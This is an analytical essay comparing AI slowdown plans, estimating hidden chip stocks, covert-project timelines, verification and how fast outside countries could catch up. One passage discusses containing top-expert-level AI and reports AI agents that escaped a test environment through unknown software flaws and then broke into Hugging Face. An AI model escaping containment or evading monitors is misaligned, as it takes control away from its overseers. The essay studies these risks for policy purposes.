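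Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S because he doubts that people and AI systems working together on alignment would reach the right answers. In comments that Zvi quotes, Soares says the honest conclusion is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people carrying out Plan A would be tempted to continue anyway. He doesn't consider Plan A hopeless, since it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

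The main argument against a shutdown is that the parties get less from it if it ends early. If an agreement collapsed in 2038, researchers would have had about three years of help from top-expert-level AI under Plan A and none under a shutdown. But if it collapsed in 2034, before developers reached the cap, researchers would have had only weaker assistants under Plan A, and the world would be closer to superintelligence than after a shutdown. The comparison depends on when the agreement would collapse, which nobody knows.

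A long shutdown also has to bring some benefit. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests using the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. An author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations would take at least about 40 years, and that clever people aren't obviously less inclined to race, since many of them work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another commenter expects the world to improve on its own, and argues that restarting AI development will be much safer if the great powers of 2126 get along as well as France and Germany do now.

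To address Alexander's fear of a collapse, the same commenter proposes dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the most advanced factories, and the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, and could use that time to negotiate a new agreement. The 10-to-20-year estimate is a rough guess, but China's experience gives it some support. According to another commenter, China has been trying to build its own EUV machine since about 2019, and the government's target for producing working chips is 2028.

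One AI 2040 author thought this proposal was plausibly at least as good as Plan A. The main worry was that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world with almost no data centers, though it would give little advantage in a world full of them.

Without such measures, a long shutdown could make matters worse. One commenter objected that the proposed version of Plan S lets chip factories expand and chip research continue, so ending the shutdown after several decades would leave an enormous overhang of computing power.

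### Plan A*: limit the chips instead

"Plan A*" keeps much of Plan A but reverses its main design choice. Governments would tightly restrict compute and let algorithmic progress continue, on the assumption that researchers with few chips make slower progress. The idea comes from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and spent many months working on AI 2040. The commenter thinks the restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible scenarios.

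The commenter gave no calculation for that range. A 20-year agreement would gain 15 years only if the restrictions slowed progress to a quarter of its normal speed. That is possible if new algorithms depend mostly on large experiments. Another commenter estimates, also without a derivation, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If small experiments are enough to find a much more efficient method, restricting chips would gain far less time.

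The choice between the two plans depends partly on which kind of overhang is worse. Under Plan A the world accumulates chips, so an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could have an enormous effect, because developers could immediately use it on a vast amount of hardware. Under Plan A* the world has less hardware but accumulates better algorithms, which covert projects can copy and nobody can destroy. Plan A* is also easier to enforce, because officials only have to control factories and machines, while under Plan A they must also judge which research ideas are dangerous.

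### Can AI stay at top-expert level for five years?

Some critics think Plan A would fail long before 2040 even if every government kept to it. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mitchell Porter argues that rapid progress with millions of AI systems working at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years.

An author replied by asking who would build it, since inspectors would watch all research on legal chips and monitors would notice people using the permitted AI systems for forbidden research. A covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The author gave such a project about a 10% chance of reaching even top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and considered a breakdown of the deal several times more likely.

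This reply deals with people who break the rules, but Porter was mainly worried about the AI systems. He thinks that with a million digital geniuses, people lose control no matter how much regulation and transparency they have. The plan is to contain the systems. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the data centers' network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards would search everyone who enters or leaves. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch every action and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that none of this would hold a superintelligence.

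It is uncertain whether Plan A's containment would hold top-expert-level AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face first escaped from a test environment by exploiting unknown software flaws, and they were less capable than the systems Plan A would contain. The breach shows that developers can misjudge what their models are able to escape from, but it doesn't show that Plan A's containment must fail, because the test environment was far less secure than the one planned.

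One AI 2040 author wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that if containment does not work for AIs at top-expert level, countries would have to pause at whatever lower level it does work. Researchers would then have weaker AI assistants, and by Kokotajlo's reasoning they might need much longer than a decade.

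## How long would a covert project need to reach superintelligence?

A covert project gets more dangerous the longer a slowdown lasts, because it keeps working while everyone else holds back. AI 2040 has a side branch in which China signs the deal but hides some of its chips and keeps developing AI in secret. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reads the branch as having China's covert project reach top-expert-level AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The permitted developers reach superintelligence in 2040, so on that reading they get there about four years before the covert project.

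That margin depends mainly on how many chips China could hide and how much the chip shortage would slow its research. If the covert project needed six years instead of fourteen, it would have superintelligence in 2036, about a year after everyone else had paused.

### How many chips could a country hide?

A supplement to AI 2040 estimates that a well-run Chinese effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its own side of the plan competently. A commenter quotes it under *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of suggestions for further research.

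According to the same commenter, the median is about 1.5 million H100e. An author replied that this number doesn't yet account for detection. The branch assumes a smaller project, with about 500,000 H100e in a world with roughly 200 million at the start of 2029.

| Case | Hidden compute in 2029 | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 H100e | 0.1% |
| Scenario branch | 500,000 H100e | 0.25% |
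| Median, before detection | 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% |

Inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. That is just above the top of this range, and is better treated as a cautious upper estimate than as the expected figure. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that countries could declare, which leaves a similar share, about 1%, elsewhere. They estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data center.

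The AI Futures Project calls its modeling a current best guess and says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan, objects that nobody really knows how much compute a secret effort would take, and that the plan's case against covert projects rests largely on estimates of it that are believable but unproven. Its author became more nervous about whether governments could suppress covert projects.

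### From 500,000 chips to more than a decade

In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research when the deal begins. The covert project has 500,000, about one two-hundredth of that research total, so it would need about 200 years to do as much computing as the whole field was doing in one year.

Research doesn't slow down in proportion, because people with fewer chips choose their experiments more carefully and because some work needs few chips. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion goes 6 times slower with 10 times less compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. If every further factor of ten costs the same again, the rule becomes:

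slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ r)

where r is how many times less compute the covert project has. A project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, and one with a two-hundredth would be about 62 times slower. A year of ordinary progress would take it 62 years.

This is far longer than the branch's fourteen years, so the ratio of 200 can't be the whole calculation. Research leaking to the project from outside must shorten the time somewhat. It may also be wrong to compare the project with the entire field, because only one company has to build superintelligence, and much of what its competitors do with their chips duplicates its work. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that in today's race, China's national total of chips matters less than whether one Chinese lab can gather enough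 of them in one place.

AI 2040's figure of a thirtieth, by contrast, is for a covert project relative to the leading companies. With r = 30, the rule gives a 14-fold slowdown, so a project that started in 2030 with one year of ordinary progress to make would finish in 2044. The match with the branch may be partly luck, since the full model has more parts, but this is the simplest way to get "more than a decade" from the published numbers.

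If the author means that the branch's 500,000 chips were a thirtieth of a leading company's, the company had about 15 million. The table uses the 15 million figure to calculate how many years a covert project would need to make one year of ordinary progress. Its three columns use the low end, best guess and high end of the AI Futures Project's range.

| Hidden compute, and what it is compared with | Ratio | 3.5 times slower per factor of ten | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
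|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e, all AI research | 1/200 | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |
| 1.5 million H100e, all AI research | 1/67 | 10 years | 26 years | 44 years |
| 500,000 H100e, one leading company | 1/30 | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| 1.5 million H100e, one leading company | 1/10 | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |

The last row is a concern for the plan because it uses the supplement's own median for hidden chips, and none of its three results reaches a decade. The square-root rule in Gan's model would give an even shorter time, because ten times less compute would make research only 3.2 times slower. That slowdown is just outside the AI Futures Project's interval.

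The estimate of one year of remaining work is also uncertain. The deal stops development in 2029, and without it superintelligence would have come in 2030 or 2031, so between one and two years of ordinary progress remain. Two years would double every number in the table, and even the project in the last row would then need about 12 years on the best guess. The amount of work left also depends on how early the countries sign, which is one reason the authors want a deal before AI automates coding.

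Chips also wear out. One commenter on the AI 2040 announcement believes most of them break after about five years of use, and couldn't remember the supplement taking this into account. If that is right and the project can't get replacements, its 500,000 chips would do 2.5 million chip-years of work before most of them failed. A leading company with 15 million chips does that much in two months. The project could make its chips last longer by using them less, but that would slow it down further. MIRI's technical governance team also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, though it knows of no good estimates of how long they last. Of the factors the fourteen-year estimate may leave out, this one helps the plan most.

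### "Don't they just have to finish the last mile?"

The commenter who worked out the dates couldn't see why a covert project would take more than ten years to do one year of work, if the countries pause a year before superintelligence. AI 2040 requires companies to publish their research, so the project could read nearly everything that others discover. By the mid-2030s, top-expert-level AI is a widespread commercial product, yet the covert project in the branch seems to start from something weaker.

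An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. The author agreed that algorithm leaks are a real question, and pointed to the plan's preference for more chips over better methods.

This convincingly answers the first half of the objection. The last year before superintelligence would be an intelligence explosion, with AI systems on tens of millions of chips doing most of the research. "One year of work" means a year with that many chips, so we shouldn't expect a company with a thirtieth of them to finish in a year.

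Published research is harder to dismiss as a source of help for a covert project. In the scenario, researchers come close to AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits all over the world notice at once because the research is public, and the AI Futures Project writes that the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. If published methods saved the covert project half of its remaining work, beyond any leaks the model already includes, the fourteen years would shrink to seven and the project would finish in 2037.

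How much leaked research would help a covert project depends on the kind of method. Anyone can copy a new model design from a paper, but a method that works only on an enormous number of chips is of no use to a project that has few. The AI Futures Project lists how regulators could steer companies toward such chip-intensive methods as an open question. It also doesn't know how much software progress would slow if governments limited only the largest experiments.

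Another commenter estimated that a human brain needs about one petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is a million billion calculations). The median stock of 1.5 million H100e can do between 1.5 and 6 million, so the hidden chips could run millions of minds like ours if somebody knew how to program them. An author replied by defending the same preference for chips, which doesn't rebut the commenter's point. A covert project would probably have enough chips to run a superintelligence but wouldn't know how to build one. The fourteen years are an estimate of how long it would take to find out.

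The second half of the objection, about the last step to superintelligence, is more serious. In the branch, the covert project needs thirteen years to reach top-expert-level AI but only about one more to reach superintelligence. If it could steal a top-expert-level model when the permitted companies finish theirs around 2035, it would skip eight of the thirteen years. On the branch's timetable, it might then have superintelligence in about 2036.

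The estimate therefore assumes that nobody steals the model, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. In its scenario, the countries quickly become confident that they can protect the weights, and they resume scaling in January 2030. The project says this date isn't essential, because countries that weren't confident could stay paused, but that it matters somewhat that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). The AI Futures Project has proposed limits on distillation and asks other researchers for better ways to bound what a covert project could gain.

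Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo said in an interview that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects. That seems right, but the plan needs a stronger claim. The transparent projects stop for about five years, so the plan only works if a covert project couldn't pass them in that time.

### What chip smuggling suggests about the number of hidden chips

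Nobody has run an inspection system like the one in AI 2040, so there is no direct test of the diversion figure. The closest evidence comes from chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

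Epoch AI, a research group, combined two separate estimates. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and unnoticed cases. It assumed that about a quarter of the trade comes to light (range 10% to 80%), which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many sellers operate on the Chinese gray market and how much each sells, which gave 700,000. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, well inside Epoch AI's interval.

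The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks because they aren't fully independent. Both of Epoch AI's counts probably include some of the same chips, and both the market estimate and ChinaTalk's build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The assumed detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion, where authorities catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%. Epoch AI says it can't tell from the available evidence whether the true rate is closer to 10% or 80%.

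Even so, the branch's 500,000 chips look modest, because private smugglers have probably already moved more than that. If all the smuggled chips still worked in 2029 and inspectors found none, they would make up 0.33% of the world's compute, which is within the supplement's range and above the branch's 0.25%.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the global stock at the end of 2025, twice the top of the AI 2040 interval. Its low estimate of 290,000 is about 1.3%. If China hid 3% of the world's compute in 2029, it would have 6 million H100e. By the same rule as before, a project of that size would need about nine years to make a year of ordinary progress if compared with all AI research, but only two years if compared with one leading company.

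There are good reasons not to apply the 3% to a treaty. The smugglers had to get past one country's export officials, and once the chips were in China, where selling them is legal, nobody was trying to find them. Under a treaty, American inspectors would work inside the country, and the Chinese government would have promised to help them. The smuggled chips also went to many different buyers who wanted them for ordinary business. CSIS's point about concentration applies here as well, since 660,000 chips spread among many owners do not form a single project. A covert project would have to gather its chips and run them together for years, which would give inspectors much more to notice than a sale does.

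Other differences favor the cheater. A government has more money and authority than a smuggling ring, and it could start with chips that are already in the country legally or that its own factories made. Two alleged cases account for about nine tenths of the smuggled compute that Epoch AI could document. Investigators may find large cases more easily, or large cases may simply make up most of the trade. Either way, a great many chips had already gone missing by the time the allegations became public.

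Hiding half a million chips seems well within a determined government's reach, and the median of 1.5 million probably deserves at least as much attention as the branch. To hold the hidden share under 1.4%, inspectors would have to do clearly better than American export controls have done so far. They plausibly could if they had access to the other country's territory.

### How likely is it that somebody would notice?

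A slower project also has more time to be discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors and spies together have a 10% chance of discovering it in any given year. A project that needs fourteen years then has a 23% chance of finishing undetected, one that needs six years has a 53% chance, and one that needs two years has an 81% chance. If a project is faster than estimated, it would therefore both finish earlier and be less likely to be caught before then.

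AI 2040 says a covert project would likely be discovered. One author wrote that other countries would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e, and that by 2040 they would be very confident that none existed. That confidence relies on new technology, especially lie detectors that work on people and AI-based audits that can check a facility without revealing its secrets. In the scenario, lie detectors become reliable in 2037, after which an official who refused to take the test would need a good excuse.

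That would be early enough to expose a project that can't finish before 2043, but too late for one that finishes in 2036. Such lie detectors may also never arrive. An author considers them about two-thirds likely in a world that pauses at top-expert-level AI, and the reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the chance of reliable lie detection in time at about 70%.

The paper estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040. This estimate covers both the chance that a project is fast enough and the chance that it stays hidden. If the median project is as fast as the last row of the earlier table suggests, most of the protection has to come from detection, which in the first half of the 2030s would depend on inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

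A commenter who argued for dismantling the chip industry put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%. The commenter also doubted that anyone would start one, because a government willing to destroy its own chip factories is presumably frightened of AI and would expect the other side to bomb a secret data center. Another commenter disagreed about the motive. Any country can gain power by having somewhat more capable AI than the agreement allows, so a government that fears AI more would ask for a lower cap and still be tempted to exceed it. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by cheating. Both sides are guessing about future governments, and the AI Futures Project's model avoids the question by assuming that China does its best to cheat.

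MIRI's technical governance team is optimistic that inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones once monitoring is in place, but it doesn't give a probability of detection. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape detection, while stressing that nobody knows. That is between 0.05% and 2.3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's figures imply was about 22 million H100e. The range overlaps almost completely with the AI Futures Project's, although the two groups recommend very different plans.

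MIRI's proposal to track leading researchers would also help. The same researcher guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its current speed. But in AI 2040, AI systems that can do this research are in use worldwide from the mid-2030s.

During a long halt, governments would also lose track of what a covert project could have achieved. MIRI's team discusses having international authorities run a closely supervised project, with only as many chips as they think a cheater might have, to see how far it gets. The team is undecided, because such a project would do some of the work that the agreement forbids. Without this test, inspectors who find no covert project after ten years would still have only a model like the AI Futures Project's for judging how worried to be about one they missed.

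### Is verification ready?

Skeptics of a slowdown say that these estimates assume equipment that doesn't exist yet. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) presents their case before arguing against it. The skeptics say that countries will accept monitoring only if it protects their trade secrets and military work. They think the equipment that could do this is immature and that a skilled government might fool it, so a slowdown has to wait for years of research.

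The article proposes "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, enter the data centers, and read internal messages, code and records of chip activity. Most AI companies already collect this information for their own use. With this access, inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. According to the article, this should be enough for many years of delay, during which engineers could develop better equipment. The article cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades without futuristic technology.

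The obvious drawback is that each country would learn the other's research secrets. AI Frontiers argues this would change little, because AI companies guard their secrets so poorly that governments can already steal them. That may be true, but a covert project that knew everything the leading companies know would be held back only by its shortage of chips, and could reach superintelligence sooner than AI 2040 estimates.

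Whole-lab inspection also works better against cheating inside known companies than against a covert project elsewhere. To find hidden sites, the AI Frontiers article relies on counting chips at the factories and comparing the total with what countries declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. The AI Futures Project assumes much the same methods and still expects to miss up to 1.4% of chips. So even if AI Frontiers is right that verification is ready, the supplement's estimate of the number of hidden chips still roughly holds.

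In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that technology will settle the dispute in either direction. He starts with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government had chosen its number by deciding how much uncertainty it could live with, and no scientist had calculated either one. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

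Daley expects AI to make verification harder, because anything that reveals cheating also reveals secrets. A country that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see. This makes its rivals more suspicious, and opponents of the agreement use those suspicions to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis tools don't end the cycle, because they help inspectors infer secrets as well as find violations.

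Daley's argument casts doubt on the assumption that governments would carry out the plan competently from the first day. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing the system that now monitors nuclear tests. If the US and China argued for two years over what inspectors may see, a covert project would have two more years to collect chips. The supplement's figures include only one year of collecting, before the deal. Daley gives no probability that inspectors would catch a covert project, however, and the argument concerns large training runs on known chips more than hidden ones.

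A commenter on the AI 2040 announcement quotes the plan's target of 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute, and similarly complains that the plan gives no such figures for cheating on chips that inspectors can already see. Even if inspectors met that target in 2029, the unverified 0.1% would be 200,000 H100e.

When a covert project is discovered matters as much as how likely discovery is. Daley writes that inspectors get no warning if they learn of a forbidden training run only after the developers have finished the model and copied it. If a project takes fourteen years, other governments would have plenty of time to act even if they found it in its tenth year. In the branch, however, the project goes from top-expert-level AI to superintelligence in only about a year, so governments that discovered it at that stage would have months to agree on a response.

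## How quickly would countries outside the agreement catch up?

A country that never signs an agreement doesn't need to hide its chips, so how long the members can wait depends on how far behind that country is. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of an online debate about pausing AI, gives the simplest version of this rule. In a "surgical pause", the leader keeps developing AI until just before it becomes dangerous, then stops for almost as long as its rivals lag. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China two years behind, the West could stop for "1.9999 years". Alignment researchers would get the most time with the most useful models, and the West would still finish first.

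A single company could do this without a treaty, and Alexander says OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to. But the leader may not know that it is about to build dangerous AI, or how big its lead is. Supporters advise being very conservative about both. A careful leader would stop somewhat early and start again well before its rivals could catch up, and each precaution uses up part of the lead.

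Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't get around the rule. Suppose the rivals are L years behind and keep going at normal speed, while the leader runs at 1/s of normal speed. The gap closes by 1 − 1/s years every year, so:

time until the rivals catch up = L / (1 − 1/s)

delay gained = L

With an eight-month lead, a country could halt for eight months or run at half speed for sixteen. Either way, it ends up eight months behind where it would have been. If its rivals keep their speed, a country acting alone can't delay its progress by more than its lead without falling behind them. Segerie makes this objection to the one to three years in Greenblatt's Plan B.

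### How far behind is China?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, whose data run to the end of 2025. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI uses benchmark results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

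CAISI's figure for the lag is a better guide than the two months suggested by DeepSeek's own results. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list in advance and included private tests, which developers can't tune a model to because they haven't seen them. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model scored almost the same on competition mathematics, but on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%.

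In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up, as reported in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Zvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind and probably six.

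*China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put the performance gap in October at about 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this is a poor guide to how many months China is behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, although CAISI put the models eight months apart overall. By late November, people in China were concerned that the gap might widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested a lag of up to nine months, because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A lag of six to eight months seems a fair estimate.

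The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, matters just as much for countries without an AI industry. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. They compare the gap in points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so some of the difference between their four months and CAISI's eight may come from how each group converts scores into months. By either estimate, a country that has never trained a large model can start less than a year behind the frontier, and members of the agreement can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

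### A seventh of the compute, but only months behind

China has far less compute than this lag suggests. According to Epoch AI figures from October 2026, reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States has 72% of the AI compute that countries have acquired since 2022, and 78% of what they added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker.

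Chinese officials and scientists often use a broader measure that covers computing in general, so it is less relevant to who can train frontier models. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports an estimate by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that China has 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46%.

The difference is even larger between individual data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

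The AI Futures Project's best guess is that research goes six times slower with ten times less compute. At that rate, a country with a seventh of America's compute would progress four to five times more slowly. Yet Chinese developers have roughly kept pace with American ones since 2023. The estimate describes an intelligence explosion, which may depend on compute more than today's research does, and national compute totals overstate the advantage of any single American company. But Chinese developers have probably kept pace in large part by learning from American ones.

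### What happens to the lag when the leader stops

If China stays seven months behind the United States, both are progressing at the same speed. If the United States then halted and China kept that speed, China would catch up in seven months.

Officials who tracked the lag in months could easily miss China catching up during an American halt. Epoch AI measures the lag as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Three months into a halt, China would have reached the level that the United States had four months before the halt began, so the lag would still be seven months. It would stay at seven months until the day China caught up, while the difference in test scores fell steadily to zero.

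China might also take longer than seven months because, as in Gan's model, it would have less and less to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so well on some tasks and so badly at hacking. Distillation can quickly bring Chinese developers close to the best released model, but they have to make the remaining progress themselves. Zvi adds that although the lag is now fewer months than before, "the months are denser now", because progress has sped up. If the United States had progressed twice as fast in its last seven months as China can by itself, China would need fourteen months to make the same progress.

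If China were eight months behind, it would need roughly eight months to catch up at its present speed, or about three years if it slowed as much as the compute rule implies. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year is near the short end of this range, which seems reasonable for a country that already has strong researchers and most of the published methods.

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, expected countries outside it to speed up. Their governments would see a chance to overtake the others and put more money into AI. She also argued that their progress would set a deadline for lifting the pause. As the deadline approached, political pressure would build to end the pause all at once, making a gradual restart difficult when it was most needed.

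### Why it matters so much whether China joins

If China stops as well, its lag no longer limits how long the United States can wait, but each country has to be confident that the other has really stopped. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is easier than people who favor a race assume. It describes a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it expects the other to. People who favor a race usually think of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

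The argument against racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is also what makes a race attractive. If that is true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it finishes. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would also endanger the country that built it if that country lost control. The argument works only if both governments believe both points. A government that expects AI to be very useful but not militarily decisive may still prefer to race.

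If China joins the agreement, how long the slowdown can last depends on how quickly the next most capable country catches up. MIRI's estimate of a couple of years applies if members do nothing to hold that country back. Members could do a lot to slow it down, because the United States, China and their close partners control nearly every step of making AI chips.

### Could outsiders make their own chips?

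MIRI describes other bottlenecks besides chip design. TSMC makes almost all of the processors in only a couple of plants, ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If the members included China, the United States and their close allies, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The agreement would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as well as the United States and China.

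China is the only country close to having a complete AI chip supply chain of its own. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. China would then still need to build machines that run reliably in many factories.

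If the US leads a slowdown without China, the prototype is a reason to expect export controls to weaken around 2030. Under a US–China agreement, members would also have to keep Chinese companies from selling such machines abroad, because those sales would break the monopoly that keeps outsiders dependent. AI 2040 has the two countries sign in 2029, when China may be about to need American suppliers much less.

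### What could a country build with the chips it has?

Countries outside the agreement could train fairly capable models on old chips. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, according to Epoch AI. One H100 chip is rated at roughly a thousand trillion calculations per second. A country running 5,000 of them at 40% of that speed could repeat the final training run in about five weeks. Repeating the training of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI speculatively puts at 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, would take the same chips about eight years. Kimi K2.5 came out only six months after Grok 4, yet it scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index.

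Copying a known model is much easier than going beyond it. The five-week figure excludes Moonshot's experiments and anything it learned from stronger models. A country outside the agreement would have to do new research to pass a halted frontier, and its share of the world's compute would then matter far more.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5%, and all other countries except the United States 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States. The table applies the AI Futures Project's rule to a group that is two years of ordinary progress behind. One column compares the group's compute with the US total, and the other compares it with the compute of a single company that has a fifth of that total, a share chosen for illustration.

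| Outsider | Share of world AI compute | Time needed, compared with all American compute | Time needed, compared with one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries except the US, China and Europe | 11% | 8 years | 2.4 years |
| Europe | 5% | 15 years | 4.4 years |
| One country with a moderate stock of chips | 1% | 54 years | 15 years |
| One country with few chips | 0.1% | about 320 years | about 90 years |

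The longest times come from applying the rule far outside the range it was made for, and China's record suggests that the rule exaggerates how much a shortage of chips slows a country that can copy others. The table also assumes that an outsider uses all its chips for AI research. Still, the difference between the first row and the last is large enough to remain despite these problems. A poor country with a few thousand chips won't soon overtake a halted frontier, but several rich countries that stayed out together might do so within a few years.

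MIRI therefore thinks it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. It also expects outsiders' stocks to shrink as their chips wear out. Better methods could reduce how many chips an outsider needs, but MIRI thinks a country short of compute would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage that way.

### Data centers and researchers abroad

Some of the largest stocks of AI chips could end up in countries that don't sign. Europe 2031 counts data center projects in the rest of the world that together would use almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031. Australia, Malaysia and Japan are among the countries with smaller but substantial projects.

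Belrose worried that companies inside a paused country would rent such data centers and keep training in secret. MIRI's proposal would make it illegal for anyone in a member country to fund, host, teach or otherwise help with banned research anywhere. Members would also gather their own chips in monitored clusters so outsiders couldn't use them remotely. Neither rule gives inspectors access to data centers in countries that haven't joined. Members could shut out a foreign customer or stop sending spare parts, but if the host government took over the data center, members would need stronger measures.

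Researchers can move more easily than chips. Belrose expected the least cautious ones to take jobs, perhaps remotely, with laboratories in countries that hadn't paused. MIRI agrees that this is a serious problem, because even a handful of leading researchers could greatly help a country outside the agreement. It suggests that members arrest people who do banned research, even if they moved abroad to do it, and discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from traveling to certain countries. Members would also pay former AI developers to work on safer projects, which would make these developers more expensive for other countries to hire.

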